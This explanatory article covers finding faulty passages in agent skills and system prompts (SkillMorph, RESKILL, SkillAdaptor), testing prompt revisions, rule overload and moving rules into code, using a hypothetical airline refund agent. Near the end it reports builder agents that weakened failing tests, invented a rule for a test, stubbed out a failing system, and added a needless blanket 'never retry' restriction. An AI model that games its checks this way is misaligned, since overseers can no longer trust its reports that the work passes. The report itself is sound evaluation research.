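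| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Priority shifts from shrinking problems to new ones. SkillMorph adjusts success counts in the same way, so an action that becomes more common in successful runs looks less suspicious.

Changes in the counts are attributed to the revision because only the skills changed between loops, but with three runs per task, they could also be due to chance. If an action had a 50% chance of producing failure evidence in each run, its counts in two sets of three runs would differ 69% of the time even if the skills stayed the same. The formula limits the effect of these chance differences, since a change from one run to two gives a weight of only 1.2.

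SkillMorph then adds up the adjusted counts from all the tasks and calculates the final scores. Combining the counts helps most with tasks that always fail. Suppose the agent pays the late refund in all three runs. Starting the refund without checking the date and opening the policy both occur in three failures and no successes, so both score 1. If the agent also opens the policy in three successful runs about the airline's cancellation rules, the score for opening the policy falls to 3/√(3 × 6), or 0.71, while the score for starting the refund without checking the date stays at 1.

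Pooling favours widespread problems. If the tasks produce 30 failing runs in total, an action that occurs in only three of them, all for the same task, scores 3/√(30 × 3), or 0.32. SkillMorph normally passes on only the ten highest-scoring actions, so it may overlook a passage that affects one unusual kind of request.

### From an action to a passage

For each of the ten actions, a model searches the skills in three stages:

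1. It reads the steps around the action, the skill descriptions and the record of which skills the agent used, and selects the skills that probably guided the action.
2. It opens the main file of each selected skill and the documents or scripts that the file refers to.
3. It compares their contents with what the agent did, looking for text that recommends the wrong action, omits a necessary condition or conflicts with other text.

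The model returns a set of line numbers, which can span several files, with the evidence and an explanation of how the text led to the action. At the airline, it might return both the step in the refund skill that tells the agent to check that the ticket qualifies and the sentence about "recent bookings" in the refund policy.

A model then proposes a revision for each action, using the record of earlier edits and what happened after them. It discards weak proposals and combines the rest into one set of changes.

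### Two failures and one reference document

Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a skill called mcp-builder. It helps agents write servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering a program's functions to a language model as tools. The skill has a main file, reference documents and test scripts.

In one task, the agent had to build a server that searches documents. The server imported a document through one connection to an in-memory database, then searched through a second connection. Such a database is private to the connection that created it, so the search found no table of documents. The server passed 11 of 13 checks.

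In another task, the agent built a server for managing notes. After testing the server, the agent shut it down with a termination signal, so it never checked whether the server would stop by itself when its input closed. The server didn't stop in that case, and it passed 16 of 17 checks.

Both mistakes came after the agent had read the same reference document. SkillMorph traced them to two of its sections, which lacked rules about sharing a connection and shutting down. It also found that the main file's section on testing recommended a particular inspection tool but gave no alternative. The revision added the two rules, corresponding checklist items, and a test procedure that works without the tool.

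The agent then passed all the checks on both tasks. On a third task, which SkillMorph had not used to revise the skill, the agent made the same two mistakes with the old skill but avoided them with the new one.

The old skill lacked knowledge and constraints rather than containing a misleading sentence, so the "location" of a fault is where a rule should have been. A developer might reasonably have put the rules in the main file instead. SkillMorph also changed all three sections together, so the success on the third task does not show which changes the agent needed.

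### Results

Ge and colleagues tested SkillMorph on two collections of skills. SWE-Skills-Bench contains 49 separate programming skills with ten tasks each. The team revised each skill using five of its tasks and tested it on the other five, then swapped the two halves and repeated the process from the original skill. CannBot is a set of 12 connected skills for writing low-level programs for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, with 15 tasks for revision and 15 for testing. The agent was Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model.

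The table gives pass^3 for the test tasks. It also includes versions of SkillMorph that lack one component.

| Version | SWE-Skills-Bench | CannBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original skills | 67.96% | 46.67% (7 of 15) |
| Full SkillMorph | 88.37% | 93.33% (14 of 15) |
| No use of earlier loops | 85.31% | 80.00% (12 of 15) |
| One run per task in each loop | 84.90% | 73.33% (11 of 15) |
| No search for passages | 82.24% | 60.00% (9 of 15) |

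In the version without the search, a model wrote revisions directly from the suspicious actions and their context. This version still achieved 70% of the full version's gain on SWE-Skills-Bench, but on CannBot it gained only two tasks, compared with seven for the full version. The search may help more when the guidance is spread over many files, as it is in CannBot. However, 15 tasks is a small sample, and scores fluctuated between loops. The full version dropped from 12 tasks to 11 in the middle loops before reaching 14.

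SkillMorph also did little damage to skills that worked. On SWE-Skills-Bench, the agent solved 126 tasks more often than before and 9 tasks less often. With CAP-Evolve, the strongest of the four other systems compared, it solved 122 more often and 36 less often.

Following only the highest-scoring action raised pass^3 on SWE-Skills-Bench to 69.39%. Following five raised it to 84.90%, and going beyond ten made little further difference. This could be because each skill had several faults, or because the highest-scoring action was often the wrong one to follow.

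The method is slow. The researchers ran three loops of about 49 minutes each for a SWE-Skills-Bench skill and five loops of about 127 minutes each for CannBot.

### Where the gains may come from

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 skills by giving agents the same tasks with and without each one. It found no statistically significant effect for 92 of them. The average share of checks agents passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

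If most skills barely help, a revision has plenty of room to add something useful, whether or not the old text was wrong. Because the ten tasks for each skill all concern the same software project, a revised skill could also improve the test results by explaining how to build and check that project. Ge and colleagues noticed that some skills included instructions to test thoroughly but did not explain how to handle missing software or set up a test environment. Filling such gaps is worthwhile, but the resulting improvement is weaker evidence that SkillMorph can identify a misleading sentence among sound ones.

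Whether a passage causes mistakes may also depend on the setup. Han and colleagues found that 40 of the 98 skills raised scores in one harness and lowered them in another, even with the same model. Many of these effects were close to zero, so chance probably explains some of the reversals. Still, SkillMorph identified faulty passages using only one model and one harness, and the same text might not cause problems for other agents.

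### Listing explanations before editing

SkillMorph needs repeated runs of many tasks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESKILL*, describe a system that starts from one failed run and has a model list several possible explanations before it edits anything. For the late refund, the list might be:

- The phrase "recent bookings" is vague.
- No instruction requires the agent to compare the dates.
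- The system prompt encourages the agent to be generous.

Each explanation starts with a weight of 1/3. The model then drafts several edits and marks which explanations each one addresses. An edit's score is the total weight of the explanations it addresses. Defining "recent" addresses only the first explanation and scores 1/3. An instruction to refuse a refund if the customer bought the ticket more than 24 hours ago addresses the first two and scores 2/3, so RESKILL applies that edit and runs the task again.

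If the agent still pays, the model reads the new run and updates the list. Suppose it keeps the explanation about generosity and adds a new one, that the agent made an exception because the customer was ill. The old explanation keeps its weight of 1/3, and the new one gets the 2/3 that belonged to the explanations the failed edit had addressed. RESKILL then picks another edit and stops as soon as the task succeeds.

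The scoring rule gives higher scores to edits that address several explanations at once. These edits are more likely to work, but when one does, it is harder to identify the cause, as with the airline's combined repair.

Deng and colleagues tested three small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on simulated household chores and a crafting game. In one crafting task, the recipe called for "1 spruce logs", but the agent wrote "1 spruce log" and the game rejected the command. Possible explanations were that the agent had corrected the grammar instead of copying the text, planned badly, or miscounted. RESKILL selected an instruction to copy item names exactly, and the next run succeeded. Two simpler methods never solved this task.

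One of these methods edits the skill directly after each failure, and the other lists explanations first, then writes a single edit. RESKILL's final success rate was on average 3.7 percentage points higher than direct editing's and 3.3 points higher than the list method's, so listing explanations by itself added only about 0.4 points. More than half of RESKILL's lead over direct editing came from one model playing the crafting game. A success means only that the agent eventually solved the task it had failed, so these figures do not show whether the edits would help with other tasks.

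### Starting from one failed step

*SkillAdaptor* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also begins with one failed run, but it uses step attribution to choose what to edit. A model lists two to four steps that might explain the failure and picks one as the first fault that a revision could fix. It then gives each skill the agent had loaded a responsibility score between 0 and 1. The system rewrites the highest-scoring skill if a skill misled the agent, or writes a new one if no skill covered the situation. It keeps a change only if average performance on a set of tasks does not fall.

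In the researchers' example, an agent had to summarise spreadsheet data. SkillAdaptor traced the failure to the sixth step of the run, then to the fourth line of a skill, which allowed the agent to finish after a superficial check. The revised skill required the agent to recalculate the results before finishing.

That is precise, but the responsibility scores are a model's opinion of one run. If the airline's agent misreads a date once, SkillAdaptor could give the refund policy a score of 0.8 even if the agent handles the same request correctly in the next 50 runs. The check on average performance would stop a harmful edit but not one that made no difference.

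Yu and colleagues tested the system without its two diagnostic steps. On a simulated shopping site, the agent succeeded in 24.6% of tasks without skills, 28.6% with skills revised without those steps, and 33.0% with the full system. On a set of office and programming tasks, the full system scored 67.2% and the version without the diagnostic steps scored 65.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

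In Ge and colleagues' comparison, SkillAdaptor reached a pass^3 of 77.14% on SWE-Skills-Bench and 60.00% on CannBot, well below SkillMorph. This fits their argument that one run isn't enough to tell a lasting fault in the skills from a passing mistake by the agent. But the two systems also differ in other ways, such as SkillAdaptor revising one skill at a time while SkillMorph can change several together.

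### Whether the systems found the right passage

All three papers measure whether agents do better after a revision, but none measures how often the system found the passage that caused the failure. An edit in the wrong place can still work. For example, an instruction to compare dates would probably prevent the late refunds if it were placed almost anywhere in the refund skill.

SkillMorph scores lower without the passage search, which is indirect evidence that the search finds useful passages. But the search also makes the model read the skills more thoroughly before it writes, which could improve the revision even if the line numbers were wrong. Giving the model plausible but incorrect line numbers would help separate the two effects. Ge and colleagues also submitted six sets of revisions to a team that develops software for AI chips, and the team accepted them all. The developers evidently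 found the edits sensible, though they may have accepted good additions without asking where the original fault lay.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, tested the first half of the method, from runs to actions, more directly. It used a similar score on the labelled runs in Who&When and repeated each task 20 times. Its method ranked the right action first in 29.35% of cases, compared with 21.74% for the plain Ochiai score and 14.36% for random guessing. SkillMorph only needs the right action to be among the top ten, which is easier, but it has less evidence, with three runs per task instead of 20.

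The second half of the trace, from the action to the text, depends on a model's judgement. The harness records that the agent opened the refund policy before it promised the refund, but the agent also opened the policy before its correct refusals. A model that looks for a sentence to explain the promise will probably find one, whatever the real cause. The next loop provides only a rough check. If early promises become rarer, the revision probably helped, but it may have contained several edits, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

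*AECG* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for agents that work in teams. Two model judges examine a failed run independently. Each must connect a specific clause in a skill to something the agent did, and must consider other explanations, such as a broken tool or an agent that ignored the skill. The system records evidence against a skill only if both judges identify that skill with enough confidence. This should reduce careless attributions, but both judges can still wrongly blame the same plausible clause.

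In *SkillSmith*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) get stronger evidence by working with larger units. They apply the Ochiai score to whole skills and tools, whose use the harness can record, and run further checks on the highest-ranking ones. During training, they also withhold skills at random to estimate the effect of each skill and of pairs of skills. This can show that the refund skill causes trouble, but not which sentence in it is responsible.

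A direct test of whether a system can find faulty passages would need skills in which the faulty text is already known. *SkillConsist* (2026) shows that people can label skills this precisely. By reading 633 skills, reviewers marked the exact locations of 442 inconsistencies, such as a function described in the instructions but missing from the code. Because reviewers only read the skills, the labels do not show which inconsistencies cause an agent to fail. To address this, researchers could introduce an error into one sentence of a working skill, confirm that it causes failures, and count how often a system identifies that sentence.

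Until someone runs such a test, the airline's developers would do best to treat the lines SkillMorph identifies as possible causes and check them with ablation and insertion tests.

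## Revising instructions without causing new failures

Suppose the airline's tests have confirmed the suspicion about "recent bookings". With the full text, the agent paid the late refund in 48 of 60 runs. When the developers replaced the phrase with the 24-hour limit, it nearly always refused. The change works for the ticket bought on 3 March, but before releasing it, the developers need to find out how else it affects the agent's behavior.

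### One revision, from proposal to release

The developers start by writing down the suspected fault and a prediction: "The policy gives no number for 'recent', so the agent treats nine days as recent. If we add a number, it will refuse this ticket and still refund one bought this morning." If the agent then refuses both tickets, the prediction has failed, and the developers can't redefine success afterwards.

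They change only the phrase in the refund policy and leave the system prompt's sentence about the benefit of the doubt for a separate test.

Meanwhile, the accounts department has complained, and a colleague suggests a quicker fix, which is to add the line "Never refund a ticket because a customer's plans have changed" to the system prompt. The developers test both versions. The table shows how many of 60 runs end correctly in this hypothetical test.

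| Test case | Right outcome | Old text | With the "never refund" line | With the 24-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket bought nine days ago | Refuse | 12 | 60 | 59 |
| Ticket bought this morning | Refund in full | 59 | 6 | 58 |
| Question about an extra bag | State the fee | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The "never refund" line does slightly better than the 24-hour limit on the case that prompted the complaint. But it also makes the agent refuse refunds to most customers who bought a ticket that morning, because their plans have changed too. A team that reran only the failed case would have released the worse edit.

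The developers also rerun every other case that used to pass. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless edit will appear to damage about two of 40 old cases. They should rerun any case that appears damaged before they reject the edit.

Next, the developers test the agent on cases that a colleague has prepared and the edit's author has not seen. These include tickets bought 23 and 25 hours ago and a customer whose card the airline charged twice, nine days ago. The agent handles the two tickets correctly but refuses to return the duplicate payment because it treats this as a late refund. The legal department confirms that the limit applies only to tickets a customer no longer wants, and the developers add this to the sentence. They then need new unseen cases, since the old ones have influenced the wording.

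Finally, they record why they made the change. Many teams skip this step. Chen and colleagues, in *Promptware Engineering*, cite a study of real projects in which developers had documented only 21.9% of prompt changes. The airline's record could be short:

- Failure: full refund on 12 March for a ticket bought on 3 March.
- Suspected fault: "recent bookings" has no number.
- Change: 24-hour limit for tickets the customer no longer wants.
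- Tests: late refunds fell from 48 to 1 in 60 runs; no confirmed damage to old cases.
- Model: the name and version used in the tests.
- Next test: at the next model upgrade.

The last two entries follow a recommendation in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a six-week study of one person's instructions for coding agents. Without these entries, nobody can tell later whether a rule addresses a weakness that only an old model had.

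Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, describes how Anthropic releases edits to its coding agent's system prompt. A designated owner must approve every change. The team runs outside tests and a larger set of its own, and it writes new tests in response to complaints. For example, users disliked it when the agent told them to go to sleep, or when it finished two parts of a five-part job and asked whether to continue. Cat Wu of Anthropic said that this process does not give the team complete confidence in an edit. A length limit that Anthropic later withdrew had passed several weeks of internal testing.

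### How far an edit reaches

When the programmer corrected line 3 of the refund function, the programming language limited what could go wrong elsewhere. If the function had returned a date by mistake, a type checker, which verifies that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects, could have reported the error before anyone ran the code. A simple search would also list every place that uses the function. No type checker would detect a limit of 24 minutes instead of 24 hours, but these tools narrow down where to look for errors.

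Developers have no such tools for prose. The scope of a new sentence depends on how the model interprets it, and the model may apply "never refund" to seat fees, vouchers or duplicate payments. Developers have some control over scope through where they put the sentence. A line in the system prompt can affect every conversation, including those about baggage, which is another reason to make the change in the refund policy instead.

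### More rules, less compliance

Each new rule can also make the agent less likely to follow the others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word, a word count range or a list of forbidden words. A program checked the essays against each rule, and the table shows the share that satisfied every rule.

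| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Part of the decline is expected because a longer list of rules gives the model more chances to break one. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays, which implies a p of about 99.4%. At that rate, it would follow all 40 rules in 77% of essays and all 80 in 60%. The actual figures were 24% and zero, so the model must also have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. The sharp decline occurred whether the rules were laid out as a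 list, a table or continuous prose.

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) tested models on 3,200 items collected from real instruction files. A model rewrote most of the items as requirements about wording so that a program could check compliance. When a file contained 40 items, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91% of those relevant to its task, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 27%. When the file contained all 3,200, each model followed only 5% of those same items.

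They describe the value of a set of rules S as

value(S) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ(S) − κ C(S)

where wᵢ is what rule i would be worth per session if the agent always followed it when it applied, qᵢ(S) is the probability that the agent does follow it, C(S) is the length of the text in tokens, and κ is the cost of a token. The probability depends on the whole set, so adding rule j is worthwhile only if

wⱼ qⱼ > κ cⱼ + Σ wᵢ × (fall in qᵢ)

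where cⱼ is the length of the new rule and the sum covers all the old ones. Suppose a file has 40 rules, each worth one unit, and the agent follows each 91% of the time. A new rule of the same value, also followed 91% of the time, adds 0.91. If it lowers compliance with the others to 88%, it costs 40 × 0.03 = 1.2. A rule that helps when developers test it alone can therefore make the file worse.

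Developers who prune instructions by deleting the rules an agent most often ignores can remove the more valuable ones, as Liu, Yang and Zhao prove. The airline's agent might greet every customer by name but often forget to compare the dates, even though each comparison is worth much more to the airline than a greeting. Developers can't see this difference from compliance data alone.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with an instruction to start every function with a particular comment. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. The task mattered more: compliance differed by 26 percentage points between two of the five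 tasks. The agent also tended to comply less as it wrote more functions in a session.

These results may be compatible, because McMillan tested one easy rule surrounded by mostly unrelated text, while all of Eliav's rules applied to the same short essay. The number of demands on a single piece of work may therefore matter more than the length of the file. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in performance for nearly all the models it tested once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. A refund request governed by five rules would be well below that number, even if the whole library is long.

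Conflicts between rules also cause some of the damage. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) studied prompts with up to ten instructions and found that growing tension between them was an important reason for the decline in instruction following. It also describes a tool that scores this conflict, so that developers can see how much a proposed instruction would add.

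### Rules that contradict each other

When two instructions contradict each other, their order can decide which one the model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 freely available models on 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as two ways of formatting the same field. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

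Moving a sentence could therefore change the airline's refunds. If the 24-hour limit and the sentence "Offer a full refund when a customer's plans change" are in the same document, the agent may follow the limit because it comes first. If the developers move the refund sentence into the service guide and the agent opens that guide later, it may follow that sentence instead. Testing the moved sentence alone would not reveal this change.

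The agent is also unlikely to point out the contradiction. In Laddha and colleagues' tests with two instructions, a search for typical phrases found that at most 2.9% of the relevant replies flagged or hedged a conflict. The scenarios were artificial and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so more capable agents may behave differently. McMillan's contradictory instruction, for example, made no measurable difference to Claude Code. That instruction prohibited comments inside functions in general, while the rule it contradicted required one specific comment, so the intended exception may have been clear.

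Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests in which Claude Code received the contradictory instructions "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The instructions came from the system prompt, skills and users, and no one had coordinated them. According to Anthropic, the model usually worked out what the user wanted but needed more reasoning to do so.

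Changing the model can also change which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows, so a library with an unnoticed contradiction could work well until an upgrade and then fail. The models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) followed each rule at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user asked for the opposite of what the system prompt required, they followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

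### Old rules and new models

Instructions tend to accumulate because every failure is a reason to add one and nothing prompts anyone to remove it later. In the system Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, the rules grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days. Manual trimming reduced them to 11,900, but three weeks later they were back above 15,000. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% said they changed rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding prohibitions.

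In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. In the old prompt, Anthropic instructed the agent to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. That rule was wrong for some users and for complicated code, but Anthropic accepted the trade-off because older models had written so many bad comments. Anthropic now instructs the agent to write "code that reads like the surrounding code", with a similar density of comments.

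Willison reports that lists of prohibitions can now make results worse. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said in the interview that the models respond very strongly to "do not do this", which causes confusion if a user later asks for the prohibited thing. Wu added that some instructions in the old prompt were right only about 90% of the time. One told the agent to verify every change to a user interface, even when the user wanted a quick wording fix. The team limited it to larger changes, though Wu conceded that "larger" is also open to interpretation.

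Anthropic tested all this on its own models and has not published the scores. OpenAI gives similar advice in its guide for GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison, and reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal tests. The evidence against prohibitions is mixed, however. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of coding agents by Zhang and colleagues in which explicit prohibitions were the only individual rules that improved performance. Differences between the models may explain the conflicting results, and Anthropic still uses the full prompt for its older models.

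The airline should also be careful about what it removes. Anthropic's experience supports removing advice about how to work more than it supports removing facts about a business. A strong model can judge how many comments suit a program by looking at the program, but it can't work out from a customer's message that the airline stops paying refunds after 24 hours.

Developers can test whether a rule is still necessary by replaying the original failure without it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for five past failures, running each task three times with its fix and three times without. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In one of these three, an agent had originally quoted a decision that a later log entry reversed. The newer model read the latest entry first, even without the rule telling it to. Together, the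 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

Three clean runs are weak grounds for deleting a rule. A failure that still occurs in 30% of runs would not appear in any of the three about a third of the time. A test can also change by accident. In the replays, the files came from the past, but the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines looked urgent. A rule about deadlines then led Sonnet 5.5 to decline the task in 7 of the 30 runs. The airline must fix the date at 12 March when it replays the late refund, or the ticket will look months old.

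### Agents that build agents

Businesses increasingly have coding agents write and revise the instructions for other agents. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do this. Each of its 53 tasks gives a coding agent, the builder, typical business material such as handbooks, customer conversations, spreadsheets and emails. Some tasks add a simulated client who knows requirements that the records omit, or an existing program to build on. The builder must produce a complete customer service agent that stays within a budget. The researchers then test this agent on simulated customers the builder has never seen.

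The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that handled 23.9% of the test conversations correctly. Agents built by an expert working with a model reached 82.2%, but the expert could see the true requirements, so this is an upper reference point rather than a typical human score. Opus 5's agents scored 72.8% for a shop and 5.9% for a bank whose rules contain 2,969 separate facts.

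Many failures began with missing knowledge. On tasks that used all of the bank's records, builders opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. They also rarely consulted the client, who in some tasks held 20 to 25 requirements found nowhere else. When builders asked the client no questions, their builds averaged 0.16, compared with 0.50 when they asked four or more. This may be because better builders asked more questions, but asking would easily have filled some gaps. One builder searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum deposit and gave up, although the client would have told them it was $2,500.

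Another builder handled a gap much as the airline's colleague handled the late refund. The client's booking system sometimes saved a booking and then timed out, so the agent couldn't tell whether it had worked. Builders that asked the client learned the correct procedure: check the booking's status and use an identifier that prevents duplicates. Without asking, this builder searched the code for the error message, found nothing, and told its agent never to retry any failed or uncertain change. That rule avoids double bookings, but it also prevents the safe recovery the client wanted.

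In six runs, the builder also responded to a failed test by weakening the test instead of correcting the agent. One builder could not find a document that the records mentioned, so it invented the missing rule, put it into a test and adjusted the agent until the agent passed. Another replaced a failing part of the booking system with an imitation and tested against that. All six runs used the same harness, Kimi Code, so other builders may be less prone to this. None of these changes could raise the final score, because the builders could not access the official tests.

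This is a good reason for the airline to keep the test cases where the agent that edits the policy cannot change them. The legal department knows what the 24-hour limit means, so it should approve any change to the expected results.

### Automatic revision with GEPA and ACE

Some methods automate the whole cycle of testing and editing. GEPA, published in 2025, starts from an existing prompt and runs the system on a few tasks. A language model reads the trajectories and any feedback, such as an error message or a grader's comment, and proposes new wording. GEPA tries the new version on a small batch of tasks and keeps it if it does better. It also keeps several versions that are each best at different tasks, so a version that handles an unusual case well can be kept even if its average score is lower. In its developers' tests, GEPA outperformed a common way of retraining the model while using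 far fewer runs.

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, treats the instructions as a playbook that grows with experience. Vasilopoulos summarises it as a cycle of generating, reflecting and curating. One model call attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into playbook entries. ACE adds or updates entries instead of rewriting the whole text each time. Its developers reported better results on agent tasks and financial questions.

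The small entries are meant to preserve detail. Vasilopoulos notes that the paper on ACE identifies a "brevity bias", a tendency for repeated rewriting to produce short, generic prompts. A model that condenses the airline's policy ten times might end up with "Check carefully whether a ticket qualifies for a refund", which sounds sensible but omits the 24-hour limit. In Vasilopoulos's own work on a large program, agents made far more errors in complicated areas when they started without detailed knowledge of the project.

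Keeping every detail can cause the opposite problem. A system that learns from the refund of 12 March might add "Refuse refunds for tickets bought on 3 March", which passes the test but is useless for the next customer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites research by Wang and colleagues in which automatically revised harnesses often fitted the tasks used to improve them and did no better than simple methods on new ones. Another cited study found that revisions could damage behaviour that used to work. Some systems avoid this better than others. After SkillMorph's revisions, the agent solved 9 tasks less often than before, compared with 36 tasks for its strongest rival.

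An automatic method for revising instructions needs the same safeguards as a human editor, including old cases that must still pass and unseen cases for deciding whether to keep a revision. A playbook that only grows will also eventually exceed the number of rules a model can follow.

### Moving a rule into code

The airline can avoid much of this for the 24-hour limit by enforcing it in the payment tool, using the corrected refund function:

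```python
def pay_refund(booking, now):
    if not refund_allowed(booking.purchased, now):
        return "Refused: ticket bought more than 24 hours ago."
    send_payment(booking)
```

The tool will now refuse the nine-day-old ticket regardless of what the customer writes, how long the prompt is, or which model the airline uses. The message includes the reason the payment failed, so the agent can explain it to the customer. If the tool refuses a valid request, the log contains the reason, and a programmer can find the exact condition that caused it. The developers could not locate violations or faults this precisely from the policy.

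In a similar case from Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, Sonnet 5.5 added a new skill but left outdated counts of skills elsewhere in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check. With the check, the system rejected the agent's work and listed the incorrect lines, and the agent fixed them in both runs that it completed. By contrast, a written rule against exaggerated time estimates made no difference to the older Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. These samples are tiny, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a larger study in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

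Code can be wrong too. In the same system, a guard that searched commands for dangerous text blocked a harmless edit because the edit quoted a forbidden command. It also let through a destructive command if the command had an extra option in the middle. The airline's payment tool has a similar fault, since it refuses to refund a duplicate payment after 24 hours. But the developers can see that the function makes no exception for duplicates, and they can add a separate function without wondering how it will affect the tone of the agent's replies.

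The limit still has to appear in the policy, or the agent will promise refunds that the tool then refuses. This creates two copies of the rule that can become inconsistent, and an agent with an outdated policy may turn customers away without calling the tool. Outdated text was the most common problem Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded, with 48 of 118 failures, though 35 of those came from a single day of checking. A model that audited the documents found only about half of 47 known outdated statements in each run. Storing the number once and having the harness insert it into the policy is safer, because the text and the code then always match.

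Code can enforce only rules that somebody can state exactly. A program can compare the purchase time, the current time and the limit because they are all numbers. "Give customers the benefit of the doubt" can't be stated that exactly. If the airline allowed late refunds after a bereavement, the tool could require the agent to record a reason, but a model or a person would still have to decide whether the customer's message and documents supported it. The airline could cap these refunds in code and send larger ones to a human. The guidance for judging each case would remain in prose, and the developers would have to keep testing it.
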